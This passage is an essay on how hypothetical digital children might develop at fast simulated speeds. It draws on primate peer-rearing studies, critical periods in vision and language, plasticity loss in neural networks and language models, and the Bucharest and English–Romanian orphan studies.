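A program could answer the child at the child's own speed. To match a human parent's pace for a child running at *s* = 100, it would have to start each reply within 10 or 20 milliseconds and, if adults speak 150 words a minute, produce 250 words per calendar second. This is an easier engineering problem than emulating a brain.

It is much less certain that a child would develop normally with such a carer. In the double-video studies a person gave the prompt replies, and *A Non-Humanoid Robot in the “Uncanny Valley”* notes that this makes it hard to separate the effect of promptness from the effect of a human partner. The Mandarin lessons have the same problem, because the live speakers responded to the babies and were also people in the room. Terrace and colleagues argue that words grow out of shared attention, in which baby and adult each know that the other is looking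 at the same thing. A program might reproduce the looks and smiles without knowing anything, which would be enough if babies need only the looks and smiles.

Infants' preferences won't settle whether a program is a good parent. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* (Zhang, 2017) reviews experiments in which the psychologist Harry Harlow and others gave motherless monkeys an artificial mother. The infants quickly became attached to it, and usually preferred one covered in cloth to one made of wire. A digital infant could presumably become attached to a mediocre program too. And if engineers built a program that could do everything a good parent does, it might well be a digital mind itself, with its own interests in how it spends the eighteen years of raising a child.

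### Children who raise one another

Digital children who all run at the same speed can answer one another without delay, and an owner who wants many of them gets this company at no extra cost. Researchers have raised monkeys with peers instead of mothers for decades. Harlow's monkeys who grew up in complete isolation rocked, were extremely fearful, and could neither mate properly nor read a threat. Zhang's review describes the effects of peer rearing as much less severe. Peer-reared monkeys still play and explore less than mother-reared ones, and clasp and suck themselves more. Monkeys with disrupted early rearing also tend to be less aggressive than others as infants and more aggressive later.

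The largest of these experiments is useful because it varied how much company the infants had. *Primate Evidence on the Late Health Effects of Early Life Adversity* (Conti, Hansman and colleagues, 2012) followed 231 rhesus monkeys randomly assigned at birth to three groups. In the first, 122 infants stayed with their mothers in a larger social group. The other infants spent their first 37 days alone in a nursery. After that, 57 of them lived in groups of four round the clock, while 52 lived alone with a cloth-covered hot-water bottle and met three peers for two hours a day. Between six months and a year of age, all monkeys born in the same year moved into one mixed group.

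Both groups raised without mothers were much more likely to develop repetitive movements such as rocking, pacing and sucking their fingers or toes. Males who had only two hours of company became ill more often, with problems found at about 27 percent of their check-ups, compared with 15 percent for mother-reared males. Females who had lived with peers all day had more wounds and hair loss than mother-reared females. Conti and colleagues conclude that a normal social life later did not make up for the bad start, though they also cite a study in which differences in anxiety and stress hormones had largely disappeared by the age of two.

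Constant company from other infants seems to have protected the males' health to some extent, but it did not replace a mother. The comparison is imperfect here because the peer-reared monkeys had also spent their first five weeks alone. Labels in this field also need checking. Rayson, Massera and colleagues (2025) corrected *Early social adversity modulates the relation between attention biases and socioemotional behaviour* to say that six of their ten "peer-reared" macaques had lived singly with artificial mothers. Their results hardly changed when they analysed the two groups separately, but with only six and four animals they would have struggled to detect a difference.

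Results from one primate species also may not hold for another. *Nursery- vs. Mother-Reared Baboons* cites evidence that nursery-reared baboons were as friendly as others after three months of age but remained more aggressive into adulthood. Orangutans live mostly alone in the wild, and *Learning to Be an Orangutan* reports many anecdotes of bullying when rescue centres raise orphans in groups.

The closest human case is a group of six Jewish orphans who arrived in the Terezín concentration camp before their first birthdays. They spent two to three years in its ward for motherless children, where they had no toys and the overworked adults had no time to play with them. In October 1945 they moved to Bulldogs Bank, a house in the English countryside, where the psychoanalyst Anna Freud oversaw their care for a year. She and Sophie Dann, a nurse who looked after them, described that year in *An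 Experiment in Group Upbringing* (1951).

The children cared intensely about one another and hardly at all about anyone else. According to the '45 Aid Society's *Bulldogs Bank*, they became upset when they were apart for even a few moments. They helped one another with coats on outings and insisted on equal treatment, but they hit, bit and spat at the staff, and at first they destroyed all the toys. The Therapeutic Care Journal's *‘An Experiment in Group Upbringing’ by Anna Freud and Sophie Dann* says they slowly became considerate towards the adults, although they never cared about them as much as they did about the group. The exception was a girl the book calls Ruth, who had been close to one adult in Terezín and who became jealous and competitive towards the other children. Freud and Dann concluded that the six were restless and aggressive but "neither deficient, delinquent, nor psychotic."

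Later follow-ups also suggest that such children can adapt well as adults, according to the Czech article *Osudy deprivovaných dětí*. But there were only six children and no comparison group. They had also suffered hunger, fear and repeated moves, so nobody can say which of their difficulties came from growing up without steady adults. Prisoners fed and washed them, so they did not raise themselves. One of the six says the Therapeutic Care Journal's account contains many mistakes.

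Deaf children in Nicaragua gave one another a language, which the adults around them could not provide. Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans lived among hearing relatives and used gestures they had invented at home. Then a new school in Managua brought many deaf children together. The teachers tried to teach them spoken Spanish, with little success, while the children developed a shared set of signs in the playground and on the bus. Younger pupils learned these signs and made them more systematic, creating what is now called Nicaraguan Sign Language.

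Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek showed one such change in *Children Creating Core Properties of Language* (2004). They asked signers to retell a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a steep street. The earliest pupils mostly expressed the rolling and the descent in a single movement, as hearing people do when they gesture. Later pupils more often used one sign for rolling and another for going down, which they could recombine with other signs.

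Having no language to inherit held back the earliest pupils. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas tested some of them as adults in a 2009 study. These adults had few signs for thinking and knowing, and most had trouble predicting what a person with a mistaken belief would do. Younger signers did better, and the older ones improved as they learned more such signs. All these children had families who looked after them, so the case shows that a large group can create a language but leaves open whether it can replace parents. A group of digital children might also need more than one generation to develop a full language. At *s* = 100, fifteen years of new pupils would pass in 55 days, but the first of them would still grow up without a full language.

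### Chiang's colonies and the breed that needs no company

Chiang's novella combines most of these remedies in one story. After hackers copy large numbers of digients, members of an AI research institute collect copies that can read. They place them on private islands with books and teaching software, run the islands at high speed and hope for a new civilisation. At first the digients go to lessons out of habit. Then they abandon their routines, treat every object as a toy and gradually lose their skills. The researchers try again with more varied groups, automated rewards and hardships that punish idleness. A few of the new groups avoid going wild, but none makes real progress.

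The characters disagree about the cause. The researchers think something is missing from the digients' genome. Derek, who is raising two digients, thinks "complex minds can't develop on their own" and mentions feral children and orphanages. The obvious experiment is to run the same digients at the same speed with equally fast adults to look after them, but nobody in the story has such adults. By the invariance argument, high speed alone can't explain the failure, but at *s* = 1 a human teacher could have stepped in.

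Another company then tries to remove the need for teachers. It designs a breed called Sophonce to learn from software, and favours asocial, obsessive minds for this purpose. The company discards most of them as psychologically malformed. A tiny fraction will happily study at high speed for subjective weeks, and some beat the sociable breeds at mathematics after far less time with people. One of these, Drayta, is superb at puzzles and says almost nothing except that he wants to solve them. Another, Andro, is an excellent personal assistant but will work only for the man who trained him. When a firm disguises its executives as that man, the trick fails within a couple of hours and the copies of Andro go looking for the real trainer.

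None of this is evidence about real digital minds, because Chiang decided how digients learn and what would happen to them. Another author could have let the islands flourish. The story also adds nothing to the evidence from orphanages, because Derek's argument already relies on that evidence. The same caution applies to the novella's broader claim that experience cannot be compressed.

The story is more useful for illustrating a commercial incentive that exists whether or not Chiang is right about digients. At 20 dollars an hour, six hours of human company a day for eighteen subjective years would cost about 790,000 dollars. A company that could breed a child who did not want company would save nearly all of that, and a buyer who tested only the child's mathematics would see nothing wrong with the child.

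## Critical and sensitive periods, and what sets their clock

If a digital child grew up without company or a clear view of the world, its carers could later supply what it had missed. Whether it caught up would depend on how readily its mind could still learn from those experiences. In humans and other animals, some abilities recover well after a late start, but others never fully recover.

### Experience that the brain expects

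Nelson, Zeanah and Fox (2019), in *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, follow the neurobiologist Eric Knudsen in distinguishing two terms that many people use interchangeably. A sensitive period is a limited stretch of development in which experience affects the brain unusually strongly. It is also a critical period if the brain needs particular information during that time and missing it permanently changes later performance. Ducklings follow whatever moves past them soon after hatching, and if nothing does, they don't learn to follow anything later, so this window is probably critical. Human infants usually become attached to a carer at seven to nine months, but many can still form an attachment later, as Romanian orphans did in foster families, so that window is probably only sensitive. Nelson and colleagues write "critical period" even for effects that they think mostly reflect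 sensitive periods, so the term in a study's title is a poor guide to whether the damage is permanent.

In 1987 the neuroscientist William Greenough and two colleagues further distinguished between experience the brain expects and experience it merely learns from. Nearly every human infant sees edges and shadows, hears speech and has a carer, so evolution could leave some of the wiring for sight, language and attachment unfinished for experience to complete. This experience-expectant development happens at particular ages and goes wrong if the input is missing. Learning chess or the way to school is experience-dependent. It can begin at almost any age, and the brain develops normally without it. Ho and King (2021), in *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression*, suggest that the two rely partly on different mechanisms. Early expected input shapes how neurons make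 and prune connections, while later experience can still change the insulation around nerve fibres.

An emulated infant would expect whatever a human infant's brain expects, including things its makers forgot to simulate. An artificial learner that starts nearly blank would have no inherited expectations, but its early learning could still limit what it learned later.

### How the window for vision opens and closes

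Neuroscientists know most about the critical period for vision. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of cortex to process images, receive signals from both eyes and respond more strongly to one of them. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed shut one eye of young kittens. When they reopened it weeks or months later, the eye was healthy, but few neurons in this area responded to it and the kittens could barely see with it. Closing an adult cat's eye had no such effect.

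Closing both eyes did less damage than closing one, which suggests that the eyes compete for neurons. In 1972 the anatomist Ray Guillery tested this idea by closing one eye and damaging a small patch of the other eye's retina. The closed eye kept its connections for the matching part of the visual field, where it had no competition.

*The Role of GABAergic Inhibition in Ocular Dominance Plasticity* (Heimel, van Versendaal and Levelt, 2011) places the window in the fourth and fifth weeks of life in rodents, from one to three months in cats, and from six months to eight years in humans. The edges are not sharp. *Modification of Peak Plasticity Induced by Brief Dark Exposure* describes a peak in cats at about four weeks, a steep fall by 12 to 16 weeks, and a slow decline until about ten months.

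Before the window opens, the cortex already has many excitatory connections, through which neurons make one another fire, but its inhibitory cells are immature. These cells release a chemical called GABA, which quiets other neurons. Fast-firing inhibitory cells that contain the protein parvalbumin seem to matter most for this window. Mice that lack one of the enzymes for making GABA never enter the window on their own. A benzodiazepine, a drug that strengthens GABA's effect, opened the window in these mice, whether they were young or adult. It worked only once, probably because the first treatment made their inhibitory connections mature permanently. In normal mice, the same drug opened the window several days early.

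If one eye is closed during the critical period, the parvalbumin cells quickly receive less excitation and become less active. *Host interneurons mediate plasticity reactivated by embryonic inhibitory cell transplantation* describes this drop as necessary for the excitatory connections to then reorganise in favour of the open eye. It is less clear why inhibition has to mature first. *Critical period regulation across multiple timescales* (Reh, Dias and colleagues, 2020) suggests that inhibition quiets the brain's internally generated activity, so that signals from the outside world stand out.

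Several molecular brakes then end the critical period. One is the perineuronal net, a mesh of proteins and sugars that forms mainly around parvalbumin cells. When researchers dissolved this net in adult animals with an enzyme, closing one eye once again shifted the cortex's responses towards the open eye. Mice that cannot form these nets stay changeable as adults. Other brakes act on gene activity and on the growth of nerve fibres. The antidepressant fluoxetine and a stimulating cage both make the visual cortex of adult rats more changeable, apparently by weakening inhibition. But Heimel and colleagues note that drugs that block inhibition in adults produce a smaller shift than eye closure does in the young, so more than one brake probably acts in adults.

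*An Extracellular Perspective on CNS Maturation* (Carulli and Verhaagen, 2021) describes perineuronal nets also closing critical periods in the hippocampus and amygdala, which are important for memory and fear. Critical periods open in sequence as the parvalbumin cells of each region mature. Reh and colleagues think language may depend on this order, since it builds on simpler skills such as telling sounds apart.

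### Late sight and late language in humans

Some infants are born with cataracts so dense that no pattern reaches the retina. Eileen Birch and colleagues reported in 2009 that when both eyes had cataracts, every three weeks of delay in surgery during the first 14 weeks of life lowered the child's vision by about one line on an eye chart. Between 14 and 31 weeks, further delay made no difference, and the children's vision averaged 20/80, meaning they had to stand 20 feet from letters most people can read at 80. When only one eye has a cataract, surgery in the first six weeks or so gives the best results, presumably because the good eye is competing with the affected one.

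Some damage from missing early input shows up only years later. In 2001, Richard Le Grand, Daphne Maurer and colleagues tested people who had been treated for cataracts at two to six months of age. After at least nine years of sight, they were still unusually bad at telling apart faces that differed only in the spacing of the features. Babies can't do this at two months, so the missing visual input had damaged an ability that normally develops much later.

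Patients in India show how much sight can recover after a far longer delay. Project Prakash, founded by the neuroscientist Pawan Sinha, provides eye surgery to children and young people who have been blind since early life and studies how they learn to see. In a 2011 experiment, five patients aged 8 to 17 examined toy blocks soon after surgery. They could match blocks by sight 92 percent of the time. When they had to pick out by sight a block they had only touched, they were right 58 percent of the time, little better than guessing. Those who returned for testing had improved greatly, one of them within five days. In 2014, Amy Kalia and colleagues found that some patients who had been blind for 8 to 17 years became much better at seeing faint patterns, and that age at surgery did not predict the improvement. Their sight still fell well short of normal. Early medical records for such patients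 are often poor, and some may have seen a little as babies.

For language, the best evidence comes from deaf people, because many grow up in loving families who can't sign. In 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport compared deaf adults who were first exposed to American Sign Language at birth, between ages four and six, or after age twelve. All had used it for about thirty years or more. The three groups did equally well on basic word order, but the later people had started, the more errors they made with the internal structure of signs.

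Those results alone could mean that any language is hard to learn late. In a 1993 study of 36 deaf adults, Rachel Mayberry compared people who learned a first language late with people who learned a second one late. Twenty-seven were born deaf and learned sign language as their first language, some of them only in late childhood. The other nine grew up hearing and speaking English, lost their hearing in late childhood, and then learned to sign. These nine repeated long signed sentences better than people who had started signing at the same age without an earlier language. An early language therefore seems to prepare the brain for later ones, even when the first is spoken and the second is signed.

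Genie is a much more famous case but far weaker evidence. Her father kept her in a room in California, mostly tied up and with hardly anyone speaking to her, until the authorities found her in 1970 at the age of 13. She learned many words afterwards but little grammar. She had also suffered years of beatings and malnutrition, and the specialists who examined her disagreed about whether she had been intellectually disabled from birth. After researchers had studied her intensively for a few years, she passed through a series of homes and was mistreated again in some of them. Any of these things could have limited her language, and she had also heard some speech as a toddler. Nobody can compare her with a child who had the same history but heard people talk.

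### A timer, experience, or both

A critical or sensitive period might end because a set time has passed inside the cells, because enough experience has arrived, or because of a combination of the two. These causes are hard to tell apart in a human child, since cells and experience normally develop together. Engineers could run the two processes at different speeds in a digital mind.

Cell transplants provide some of the best evidence for an internal timer. Researchers transplanted inhibitory cells from mouse embryos into newborn mice. Heimel and colleagues report that a second critical period opened when the transplanted cells were about four weeks old, whether the host had received them at one day old or ten. Human babies born up to three months early don't sort speech sounds into the categories of their native language any sooner than other babies, despite hearing up to three extra months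 of speech outside the womb. Deleting the daily-rhythm gene *CLOCK* from parvalbumin cells alone delays the critical period for vision in mice.

A cell's surroundings also affect the timing. *Precocious deposition of perineuronal nets on Parvalbumin inhibitory neurons* reports that nets form unusually early around young cells transplanted into an adult brain, so the cells don't set the timing of every step by themselves. Raising cats, rats or mice in darkness makes the window open later and stay open longer, according to *Enhancement of visual cortex plasticity by dark exposure*. Light normally raises the level of BDNF, a growth factor that helps inhibitory connections mature. Mice with extra BDNF enter the window on time even in the dark, which suggests that BDNF is one of the main links between light and the timer. In 1999, Daphne Maurer and colleagues tested 28 infants immediately after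 cataract treatment. Even the nine-month-olds saw no better than newborns at first, but the infants' sight started to improve after an hour of visual input.

The evidence suggests that cells mature partly on their own schedule, but that several steps require signals only experience provides. Stressful experience may even speed up some of these steps. Delaying experience is also harmful, because neurons in the visual cortex gradually lose their selectivity if an animal stays in the dark for too long.

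A faithful emulation would include both the timer and its dependence on experience. The daily-rhythm genes might complicate the timing, since biological clocks are set partly by light and darkness. If a child at *s* = 100 lived in a simulated house with a live view of the physical world, it would see one sunrise every 100 subjective days, and nobody knows whether that would shift its critical and sensitive periods.

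### A window that closes after 27 days

Suppose engineers run an emulated child's nerve signals at normal speed, so that it can live with a human family, but run the slow chemistry of its maturation at 100 times normal speed. They might do this by mistake or because they want an adult sooner. If that chemistry alone controls the window for vision, which in humans lasts 7.5 years (from six months to eight years of age), the window passes in 27 days. When it closes, the child has had 1 percent of the normal visual experience.

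The result is different if experience also controls the window. Let *k* be the speed of the timer and *u* the rate at which useful input arrives, both relative to an ordinary childhood. Let *a* be the share of maturation that follows the timer, and suppose the rest follows experience. Maturation then advances at rate *ak* + (1 − *a*)*u*, and the child receives a fraction *u* / (*ak* + (1 − *a*)*u*) of the normal input before the window closes. This model is much simpler than any real brain, but it shows how much a partial link to experience would help when *k* = 100 and *u* = 1.

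| Share of maturation that follows the timer | Calendar time until the window closes | Share of normal input received |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 27 days | 1 percent |
| 50 percent | 54 days | 2 percent |
| 10 percent | 8 months | 9 percent |
| 1 percent | 3.8 years | 50 percent |
| None | 7.5 years | 100 percent |

Tying the window entirely to experience would avoid the loss, but the window would then take 7.5 calendar years to close, so the engineers would save no time. A partial link helps little, because the child misses half its input even if only 1 percent of maturation follows the fast timer.

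A child that runs at *s* = 100 throughout but learns about the world from a live camera has the same problem, because 7.5 subjective years contain only 27 days of outside events. If its whole world runs at the same speed as the child, then *u* = *k* and it receives all the normal input for any value of *a*, as follows from the invariance argument.

Designers who wanted a timer driven by experience would also have to decide what counts as experience. A counter that added up hours of video would close the window on schedule even if the video was blurred. A more sensible rule might close it once the child stopped improving at predicting what it would see. But a child in a bare simulated room would soon learn to predict everything in it, and its window would close before it had seen anything else.

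### Blurred images

Artificial neural networks are useful here because they have no maturational timer unless someone adds one. They consist of layers of simple, connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of those connections. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained such networks to recognise objects in pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each picture to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. After some number of epochs (passes through the training pictures), they switched to sharp pictures and trained for another 160 epochs.

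If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and in the worst cases it made three times as many errors. A 40-epoch blur did the most damage when it began around epoch 30 and very little when it began late. Both curves closely resemble those for kittens with one eye closed, although epochs can't be converted to weeks.

Other changes to the pictures also had effects like those seen in animals. Networks that started with upside-down pictures recovered quickly after switching to upright ones, and human adults can also adapt to goggles that invert their view. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less lasting harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues compare this with rearing animals in the dark. They think the network learns nothing from noise, but learns from blurred pictures that the world has no fine detail.

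To find out why the damage lasted, they estimated how much the network's answers depended on each connection. This dependence rose steeply early in training, when the network was most sensitive to blur, and then fell while its accuracy kept improving slowly. In a network that saw blurred pictures for too long, the higher layers took over more of the processing, and the middle layers remained underdeveloped even after the pictures became sharp.

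If this result carries over to artificial learners, low-quality graphics could be worse for a digital child than no graphics. If an owner saved computing power by using coarse textures in a simulated nursery, the child might see poorly for the rest of its life, even through a sharp camera. However, these networks learned only to label small pictures, so they are weak evidence about how a mind would develop.

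Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found a similar effect in networks simple enough to analyse with equations. Two pathways, like two eyes, receive the same input, and the network adds their outputs. Each pathway multiplies the input by the weights of each layer in turn. During training, a layer changes in proportion to the remaining error times the product of the other layers in its pathway. If every layer has strength 0.2 in pathway A and 0.1 in pathway B, A's weights change 2³ = 8 times as fast as B's when each pathway has four layers, but only twice as fast when each has two. A small lead therefore grows, particularly in deep networks, until the leading pathway has removed the error and the other stops learning.

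Blocking one pathway for the first 150 epochs of training left the other to learn everything, while blocking it late made almost no difference. Kleinman and colleagues also repeated Guillery's experiment by permanently removing one feature from the open pathway, and the blocked pathway later learned only that feature. The network as a whole still learned the task, so the damage would show only when the blocked pathway was tested alone, much as a person with one lazy eye may not notice it with both eyes open. Such competition could affect any digital mind that learns from several senses at once.

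### Networks that learn for too long

Networks can also become worse at learning after very long training, which resembles ageing more than a childhood window. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of small tasks in a row, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The networks reached up to 88 percent accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as badly as a network with no hidden layers, although the tasks had not become harder. In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot got better at walking for about 3 million time steps, then got worse until it failed every time, even though its surroundings never changed.

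Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same problem in language models. They trained models on eight languages in rotation and, after each round, measured how quickly a copy could learn Vietnamese. Every model eventually became slower to learn it. The effect was small and began later in larger models, but doubling a model's size delayed it by a factor of only about 1.8. Models trained on all eight languages mixed together also declined, so sudden changes of language can't be the only cause. By extrapolation, a model with a billion parameters should begin to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). This fits the finding of *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) that longer initial training can make a model harder to adapt afterwards.

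These results suggest that a digital mind could become less able to change even without a developmental timer. If it lived for thousands of subjective years, this might be a greater risk to it than a sensitive period in childhood.

### Second languages in machines

Researchers have used language models to test whether learning a first language is enough to end the sensitive period for language learning. People who start a second language late usually end up less fluent than those who start young. Adults who emigrate seldom forget their first language entirely, but Korean children adopted by French families forgot Korean, including some who had lived in Korea for as long as eight years.

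In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) found neither pattern in models trained on German or Finnish and then on English. The models learned English at least as well after a first language as when they received both languages together from the start. They also forgot most of the first language once training on it stopped, and training eight times as long on each language did not prevent this. These results refute the claim that every successful learner must develop a critical period for language, but they are only weak evidence that the human critical period is innate.

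Constantinescu and colleagues then added an artificial brake by penalising changes to the connections that mattered most for the first language after the models had learned it. The models kept much of their first language and learned English badly, which is closer to the human pattern. In *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026) used the same brake in a much smaller model to see how its internal representations changed. They trained only one model per condition, so their results are preliminary.

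Results from speech models are mixed. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, used recordings of parents talking to young children. They found that models that started English later, after more Japanese or French, distinguished English sounds at least as well as those that started earlier. But Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, found lasting effects when they imitated international adoption by switching speech models abruptly from one language to another. Within 4,000 training updates of a switch from German to French, a model was hardly better at German than if it had ignored the audio. Yet models that had lost a language relearned it 14 percent faster than models new to it learned it. Korean adoptees in Sweden and the Netherlands also relearn Korean sounds faster than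 other people learn them.

The traces were mainly in the lowest four of twelve layers, which process sound at a level below vowels and consonants. Replacing the earliest layers with those of a model that had never been trained on the language removed the advantage. Koga and colleagues measured the ninth layer, so they may have missed such a trace, although the two teams also used different kinds of model and training.

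Plantinga and colleagues argue that low-level features resist change because everything above them depends on them. This would explain why blur did lasting harm to Achille's networks and upside-down pictures did not, and it would mean that some critical periods in humans need no biological timer. But it can't explain why mice respond to a benzodiazepine, why transplanted cells keep their own schedule, or why adult humans remember their first language when standard models lose theirs.

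### Windows that never close

The makers of an emulation could try to keep its windows open by leaving out the simulated nets and other brakes. For artificial learners, Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny fraction of the network's least-used units to random values at each step. Networks trained this way kept learning for as long as the experiments lasted. The environment may also help, since *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks lose less of their ability to learn when their tasks change gradually.

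Such a mind would probably be less stable. A human adult can wear an eye patch for a month without losing sight in the covered eye, but an adult whose visual window had never closed might lose it. In 2009, Nadine Gogolla and colleagues dissolved the nets in the amygdala of adult rodents, and fear memories that the animals formed afterwards could be erased. That might be welcome after a trauma, but it would be dangerous for a mind that had to remember what could hurt it. None of these experiments tested affection or values, though both might also be easier to overwrite in a mind that stayed as changeable as an infant's.

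Constantinescu and colleagues measured this trade-off by varying the strength of their artificial brake. With a strong brake, the model kept its first language but learned almost no English, while with a weak one it learned English and lost the first language. In another experiment, models without a brake kept their first language, English, if they continued to train on it alongside German or Finnish. A digital mind with open windows might likewise keep whatever it practised, but it would have to spend part of its life rehearsing what a human adult remembers without effort.

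It might be better to keep most windows closed and reopen one only when there is a reason. Researchers have done something like this with adult mice, whose visual cortex could change again after two weeks in the dark. A digital mind could save a checkpoint before reopening a window and return to it if the new learning damaged something else. But harm to an old skill may take months to show, and a rollback would then erase those months of the mind's life too.

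## What children raised without steady care show

Children who spend their first years in orphanages can recover a great deal after they join a family, but some of their social and attention problems last into adulthood. These children are the closest human parallel to a digital child whose carers are absent, late or always changing. Institutional rearing means raising children in an orphanage or similar home, where each carer looks after many children and staff change often. Children raised this way usually experience psychosocial deprivation, which is a lack of responsive care and stimulation, even when they have enough to eat and nobody abuses them.

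The two most informative studies concern Romania. Nicolae Ceaușescu's government restricted abortion and contraception to raise the birth rate, and parents left tens of thousands of children in state institutions. After the regime fell in 1989, British families adopted some of these children. About a decade later, American researchers arranged foster care for a younger group.

### The Bucharest trial

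The Bucharest Early Intervention Project is the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to an orphanage. Researchers screened 187 young children in six institutions and excluded 51 who had serious medical conditions. The remaining 136 were about 21 months old on average, and their parents had abandoned them at birth or soon after. The researchers drew the children's identifiers from a hat, keeping siblings together, to assign 68 to foster care and 68 to usual care, which at first meant staying in the orphanage.

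Bucharest had hardly any foster care, so the team recruited and paid 56 families. Social workers supported the foster parents and encouraged them to commit emotionally to the child. When the children were four and a half, the trial ended and the Romanian government took over. Child-protection authorities decided where each child lived, and by age 18 all but 13 of the usual-care children had also moved to families. The researchers still compare the two groups as they were randomly assigned. The trial therefore compares an early, well-supported family with a later family or none, and probably understates the harm of a whole childhood in an institution.

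*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (King, Guyon-Harris and colleagues, 2023) combined 7,088 observations of 130 of the children, made when they were between 30 months and 18 years old. It expressed each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the children's scores were spread.

| Outcome | Effect of foster care | 95 percent confidence interval |
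|---|---|---|
| Reactive attachment symptoms (not seeking or accepting comfort) | −0.61 | −0.81 to −0.39 |
| IQ | +0.39 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Indiscriminate sociability (treating strangers like familiar carers) | −0.35 | −0.56 to −0.15 |
| Physical growth | +0.28 | 0.07 to 0.48 |
| Anxiety, depression and similar problems | −0.22 | −0.42 to −0.03 |
| Aggression and rule-breaking | −0.15 | −0.32 to 0.05 |
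| A measure of the brain's electrical activity | +0.06 | −0.16 to 0.29 |
| Symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | −0.05 | −0.24 to 0.15 |

Foster care helped most with the problems most specific to lacking a carer, and it had no clear effect on attention. The benefits mostly appeared by 30 months and stayed about the same size, but the groups differed in aggression only as adolescents. Carers reported many of the symptoms, and King and colleagues note that foster parents may describe their children more favourably than orphanage staff do. That can't explain the gain in IQ, which the researchers tested directly.

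Among children placed with foster families between 7 and 33 months of age, those placed earlier tended to have higher IQs. This comparison is weaker than the main one, because the study randomized which children got a family but not the age at which they got one. For IQ, growth and brain activity taken together, the advantage of early placement was clear at age three and a half but no longer detectable at sixteen. This doesn't show that placement after age three works equally well, because every child in the foster group was placed before then.

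By adolescence, stability mattered more. At the last assessment, 37 of 65 foster children no longer lived with their original foster family. Those who had stayed scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on the combined measure and had fewer psychological symptoms. The two groups had looked alike at the start of the trial, so the children who moved probably did not start out more impaired. But the trial did not randomise which placements lasted, and a difficult teenager can cause a placement to break down.

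### The Bucharest children as adults

The advantage in IQ lasted, although the children remained far behind their peers. Humphreys, King and colleagues tested 95 of the participants at 18 (*Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, 2022). The foster-care group had an average IQ of about 73 and the usual-care group about 65, a difference of 9 points after statistical adjustment. Young people from the same city who had never lived in an institution averaged about 95. Some of the gap between them and the other two groups may come from poor nutrition or care before birth, since this comparison group was not randomised.

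Humphreys and colleagues also examined how foster care had raised IQ. The quality of care they observed in early childhood statistically accounted for 49 percent of the effect, and the security of the child's attachment at three and a half accounted for 71 percent. These percentages overlap because good care makes a secure attachment more likely. Height, weight, head size, motor development and hormonal response to stress did not account for the effect. This suggests that the relationship mattered more than nutrition, but a good foster mother also talks and plays with the child and finds a better school, and the analysis can't fully separate the effects of these from the effect of the relationship.

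The same pattern appears in everyday skills. In *Developmental Psychology*, Megan Hare and colleagues reported on 93 participants whose average age was nearly 19. *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the foster-care group functioned like typical people aged 15.2 and the usual-care group like those aged 12.5. The foster-care group's advantage was clearest in communication and social skills. Both groups were well behind people who had never lived in an institution.

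One later result was worse for the foster-care group. In *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*, Mens, Jopling and colleagues (2026) found that at about age 22 this group had a higher body mass index and larger waists than the usual-care group. They suspect that children who grew quickly after a deprived start continued to gain weight. More adult results should follow. Syfrah (2008), a website that copies trial registrations, lists assessments of IQ, psychiatric symptoms and brain structure at age 21, with completion expected in March 2027.

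### Adoption to Britain

The English and Romanian Adoptees study follows 165 children whom British families adopted from Romania, most of them from institutions, and 52 children adopted within Britain before they were six months old. The Romanian children had usually entered the institutions within weeks of birth and stayed for up to 43 months. Conditions were much worse than in most orphanages. Children were often malnourished, lay in cots with hardly any toys, and had very little contact with adults.

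Almost no child left these institutions before 1989, so the length of a child's stay depended mainly on the child's age when the government fell. Although this is not a randomised trial, *Do natural experiments have an important future* concludes that the lack of earlier departures largely rules out bias from healthier children leaving sooner. It questions, however, whether the findings apply to milder and more common forms of deprivation.

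Children who left before six months did about as well as the British adoptees, and *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* describes them as largely unaffected at every age. Problems with attention, social behaviour and thinking were much more common among those who stayed longer than six months, but each further month added little to the risk. All of these children entered as young babies, so the study can't distinguish the effect of spending six months in an institution from the effect of still being there at six months of age. The threshold comes just before the age when infants normally become attached to a particular carer, which is consistent with an attachment explanation but doesn't prove it.

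The brain scans show a more gradual relationship. Mackes, Golm and colleagues (2020), in *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure*, scanned 67 of the Romanian adoptees and 21 of the British ones as young adults. The Romanian adoptees' brains were 8.57 percent smaller on average, and each additional month in an institution was associated with a brain about 3 cubic centimetres, or 0.27 percent, smaller.

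The loss per month may not explain the whole difference. The average stay in the whole Romanian group was about 12.5 months. If it was similar among those scanned, a loss of 0.27 percent per month explains only 3.4 of the 8.57 percentage points. The first months might have done more damage than later ones, or the Romanian and British babies might have differed for reasons unrelated to the institutions. The loss per month is better evidence, because it compares Romanian adoptees with one another. It remained after Mackes and colleagues adjusted for adult height, birth weight, weight at adoption and genetic variants linked to brain size.

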